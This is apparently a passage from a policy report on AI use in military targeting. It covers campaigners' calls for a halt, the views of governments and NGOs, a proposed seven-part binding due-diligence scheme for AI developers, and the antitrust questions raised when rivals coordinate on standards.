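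On 15 June 2026, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*, campaigners published a statement against the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The published version of Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* lists 137 organizations and 165 individuals as signatories, including Amnesty International, SOMO, dozens of Google employees and seven people who gave OpenAI as their employer.

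The signatories argue that AI suggests targets faster than people can properly check them. Officers may then approve suggestions out of habit, especially if a computer's answer looks objective. The data may be wrong, biased or illegally obtained, and nobody may be able to explain a mistake afterwards. The signatories therefore believe that neither a "human in the loop" nor limits built into a model can currently prevent the harm.

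The signatories want companies to stop selling and servicing AI systems for choosing human targets. They also want companies to withhold other AI that supports military decisions, including language models, until accountability and meaningful human control are possible. Finally, they ask companies to refuse contracts with any army or armed group that commits "possible violations of international law". This last demand would probably exclude almost every army that has fought a long war, including one defending its country against an invasion.

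The signatories cite reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours as evidence of speed. That is about one every 86 seconds, but several teams can check targets at once. If each target needed one hour of a trained person's time, 42 people working nonstop could check them all, or about 125 people in eight-hour shifts. The figure is alarming, but it does not show that careful review was impossible. Outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and how long they took to judge whether it was.

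Other groups want a halt but attach clearer conditions for ending it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until armies stop using unreliable or unlawfully gathered data, keep the pace within what users can mentally handle, and can explain and trace what their systems do. Human Rights Watch also argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. PAX, a Dutch peace organization, wants suppliers to stop until there are international rules and effective safeguards. PAX's *When algorithms go to war* also asks investors to demand guarantees from the companies they finance.

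The campaigners' reasoning is similar to due diligence, under which a company that cannot prevent or reduce a severe harm should consider ending the relationship. They have in effect applied that test to all military targeting and concluded that companies should not supply any of it at present. A binding procedure that judged each sale separately would satisfy them only if it rejected every sale.

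### Leaving the decision to governments

SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) reports that governments at the UN have welcomed advice from industry but stressed that governance decisions "should remain the sole prerogative of states". They were discussing international rules, not whether a company may refuse a contract. The US Department of War went further in its dispute with Anthropic, demanding to be allowed to use the company's model for any lawful purpose.

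The democratic argument from that dispute applies here too, since voters can remove a government but not a developer's chief executive. A government also knows things about a threat that it cannot share with suppliers. These are good reasons to distrust a system in which a few executives decide which wars a country can fight, but they are much weaker when the buyer is a military regime.

An elected government can also regulate sales. If a parliament required developers to examine foreign security agencies before supplying them, elected politicians would still be making the rules. Many governments already license arms exports for similar reasons. The dispute is therefore about whether a government should accept any outside check on its own army.

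SIPRI researchers Blanchard and Bruun warn that formal control is not enough, because companies can gain undue influence over the rules if officials depend on them to explain what is technically possible. Governments still have to agree on what they want from UN talks on military AI, and they will discuss this in Geneva in 2027 and 2028.

### The facts in dispute

Campaigners for a halt and supporters of binding checks disagree about whether people can review AI-suggested targets well enough in a real war. Armies could help settle this by publishing how often reviewers reject a suggestion and how often approved targets are later found to be civilian. A low rejection rate combined with many mistakes would be strong evidence of careless review, though even a very low rejection rate would not prove it alone, since the suggestions might be good.

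Supporters of voluntary and mandatory rules disagree about whether companies will act without the threat of a penalty. American companies kept filing minerals reports after officials signalled that they would not enforce part of the rule, which slightly favours the voluntary side. But most of those companies still could not say where their minerals came from. For AI, a useful test would be whether developers that follow voluntary standards turn down or change more contracts than those that do not, but nobody publishes the figures needed to check.

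It is also unclear whether a refusal reduces harm or only moves it to another supplier, and whether governments' own lawyers and courts stop unlawful uses of AI. Someone who trusts those controls has less reason to want a company to check as well. The disagreement over whether they work is the hardest to settle because cases in which an army's lawyers blocked an attack rarely become public.

### Seven parts of a binding scheme

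Earlier schemes have tried most of the parts that a binding version would need.

| Part | Earlier scheme | Problem it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of triggers | The UN Working Group published general triggers; the American minerals law named the DRC and its neighbours | Microsoft has not published its triggers, so outsiders cannot tell which sales they cover |
| Written decision before release | France requires a published vigilance plan, though not for each sale | Telenor could not show the contact point an assessment of the sale it chose |
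| Independent reviewer | Auditors check smelters; accredited assessors check members of the Global Network Initiative | Microsoft's first review depended partly on employees who may have kept quiet |
| Publication with protected annexes | The Global Network Initiative publishes general results and keeps full assessments confidential | Details can endanger informants, but complete secrecy hides poor work |
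| Contract terms allowing suspension | Microsoft relied on its terms of service to disable services; the EU directive will require suspension as a last resort | A supplier may have promised to keep serving an abusive customer |
| Remedy for victims | French law lets victims sue; Telenor's critics proposed a fund | Lafarge's former employees had received nothing when the Paris court gave its verdict |
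| Penalty | The EU directive will allow fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | Since 2017, American companies have had little reason to fear punishment for skipping due diligence on minerals |

No campaign group or government has proposed all seven parts together for AI developers. The combination and the details below are the author's inference, except for details attributed to a named group.

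The trigger list should cover customers as well as places. Any sale to the security forces of a government involved in an armed conflict would be a trigger, wherever the servers are. This would have covered Unit 8200's recordings stored in the Netherlands. Listing a country should require an analysis but never an automatic withdrawal, because many buyers simply left the small group of countries named in the American minerals law.

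In the written decision, the developer would state who approved the sale, whom it consulted, what harm it expects and which events would make it suspend the service. Listing those events could partly solve the procedure's main weakness, its lack of a threshold for refusing or leaving. In the Karsovian example, a developer might write that it would suspend the ministry's account if police detained people for criticizing the government. A regulator would find it hard to prove that the original decision was wrong, but could easily check whether the developer kept to this condition. The reviewer would need the power to reject conditions so weak that they would never apply.

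A regulator should choose the reviewer. Members of the Global Network Initiative choose their own assessors and have an incentive to avoid the strictest ones. Developers could pay for the reviews through a shared levy. Human Rights Myanmar's UN-backed auditors would be more independent of any one government, but the United States would probably refuse them access to military contracts. National reviewers with security clearances are more realistic, although they may be less willing to criticize their own government's allies.

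The developer could publish a summary with the country, the type of customer, the decision and the conditions. Only the reviewer and regulator would see the annex, to protect informants, security details and classified uses. Civil society experts told the Global Network Initiative that outsiders need meaningful transparency to warn companies about risks and connect them with the people affected. The Initiative thinks companies need more guidance on which information would be most useful, so a regulator might test the summaries with local groups before settling on a format.

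The same experts recommend contract terms that let a company withdraw if a government breaks the contract or international law. The June statement cites reports that Google and Amazon suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. It is hard for one supplier to refuse such concessions if its rivals will make them. A law requiring such an exit clause in every covered contract would remove that pressure.

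The UN human rights office wanted the EU directive to combine supervision by a regulator with civil liability, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Both are useful because a regulator can act before anyone is hurt, but only a court claim or a fund compensates victims. Human Rights Myanmar's proposed fund may reach more people than lawsuits, because a prisoner can hardly sue and it is difficult to prove that one model's output led to one arrest. The fund could draw on fines and make smaller payments with less proof, and victims with strong evidence could still sue for more.

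Developers should face penalties if they skip the procedure, mislead the reviewer or ignore their own conditions, but not if an honest judgement turns out badly. Penalties for honest judgements would lead developers to refuse difficult customers, including hospitals. Victims could still seek compensation if a developer's carelessness contributed to the harm.

### Cost, speed and box-ticking

A developer might leave a poor country rather than pay for due diligence there. In a hypothetical case where a proper conflict analysis costs $200,000 and the country brings in $50,000 a year, a developer that considered only money would leave. If ten developers shared the analysis, each would pay $20,000 and could stay profitably. A public body should therefore pay for or organize a common analysis of each high-risk country, so that each developer only has to study what its own product adds.

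A lighter duty for consumer apps would also reduce withdrawals. A developer could use the common analysis, consult a few local groups and test the model in local languages, without seeking a reviewer's approval. If it still wanted to leave, it would have to assess the effect of leaving. A law should not force a company to stay, but requiring this assessment would make leaving less attractive. Even with these measures, some developers would still withdraw, especially from very small markets.

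Box-ticking is a serious risk because it has happened in minerals, where many companies sent questionnaires to suppliers and received incomplete answers. A reviewer can look for signs of real work, such as interviews with people on different sides and decisions that changed. A French court judged La Poste's risk map too general, which shows that an outsider can assess quality. But a developer could still decide to sell first and then produce a convincing file, so the reviewer should see drafts and talk to employees in private.

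Developers also release models too quickly to interview villagers in a war zone before each launch. But they can do most of the work before the model is ready, by studying political tensions, armed groups and a ministry's record, and spend the last few weeks on what the new model changes. This final step might take a few days for an ordinary update to an existing app. A new contract with an intelligence service can wait for a longer review.

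Civil society experts told the Global Network Initiative that slow due diligence can put lives at risk. A regulator could therefore allow emergency access to a medical or translation service and require a full review within a fixed period. Campaigners working on Myanmar have also suggested that approvals expire, so that developers must review systems again using new evidence. Expiry would be particularly useful for AI agents, which can become more dangerous when a customer connects them to new data.

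### Rivals, secrecy and retaliation

A customer that one developer refuses may go elsewhere, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. A law covering all large sellers in a market would make switching harder than one company's voluntary promise would. It would help most where the customer needs the latest model, frequent updates or engineers on site, and do little where an older open-weight model is good enough. Requiring due diligence before developers publish new weights could slow the supply of open models, but nobody can recall the weights already online.

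Security agencies will often refuse to say how they use a model. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) calls on governments to accept independent oversight and to stop using "national security" as a blanket reason to avoid regulation. This demand is fair, but it leaves open what a developer should do when a government refuses.

One answer, again the author's inference, is to let the agency explain the use to a reviewer with a security clearance instead of to the developer. If the agency refused, the developer would have to treat the risk as unmanageable and decline the sale. Governments would be more likely to accept this for sales to foreign customers than for sales to their own armies. A law that exempted the developer's home government would be inconsistent, but it might still prevent some of the worst sales.

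A powerful government can also punish a supplier for imposing limits, as the United States did when it excluded Anthropic from military work. A legal duty would give the supplier some protection, because it could not negotiate the limits away and the government could not easily find a rival without them. This works best if the same government imposes the duty. If a European rule conflicted with the Pentagon's wishes, an American developer could be fined for breaking the rule or lose contracts for following it. This objection is the hardest to answer, because the country with the most influence over frontier developers currently wants fewer limits on military use.

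### Can rivals agree on standards?

Developers that write a voluntary standard together risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sharing research on a country's militias is unlikely to cause much legal trouble. A joint promise not to sell to that country's interior ministry is riskier, because a court may treat it as an illegal boycott even if the developers' motive is good.

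A September 2026 lawsuit shows how sensitive the issue has become. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say the coordination began earlier and cite a July statement by senior employees of several developers.

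The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for the same idea may not be enough. They object to private coordination, but accept that a company can slow down on its own and that companies can ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The complaint concerns the pace of development, not human rights checks, but the same reasoning could apply to rivals that jointly decide which countries get a model.

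In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the work need not wait for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the request an attempt to keep competitors out. The article describes the requested exemption as broad, not narrow.

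Outside experts disagree about how much antitrust law needs to change. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were updating their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

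A law requiring heightened due diligence would probably solve more of the problem than an exemption would. This is an inference, though it fits the plaintiffs' distinction between private agreements and public regulation. A regulator would set the triggers and publish the common country analyses. Each developer would then make its own decision about each customer, without discussing prices, launch dates or planned refusals with its rivals.

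Developers that decide separately are also less likely to abandon a country all at once. When many buyers left Congo together, miners there lost their income. Developers may still leave together if the law makes staying too expensive.
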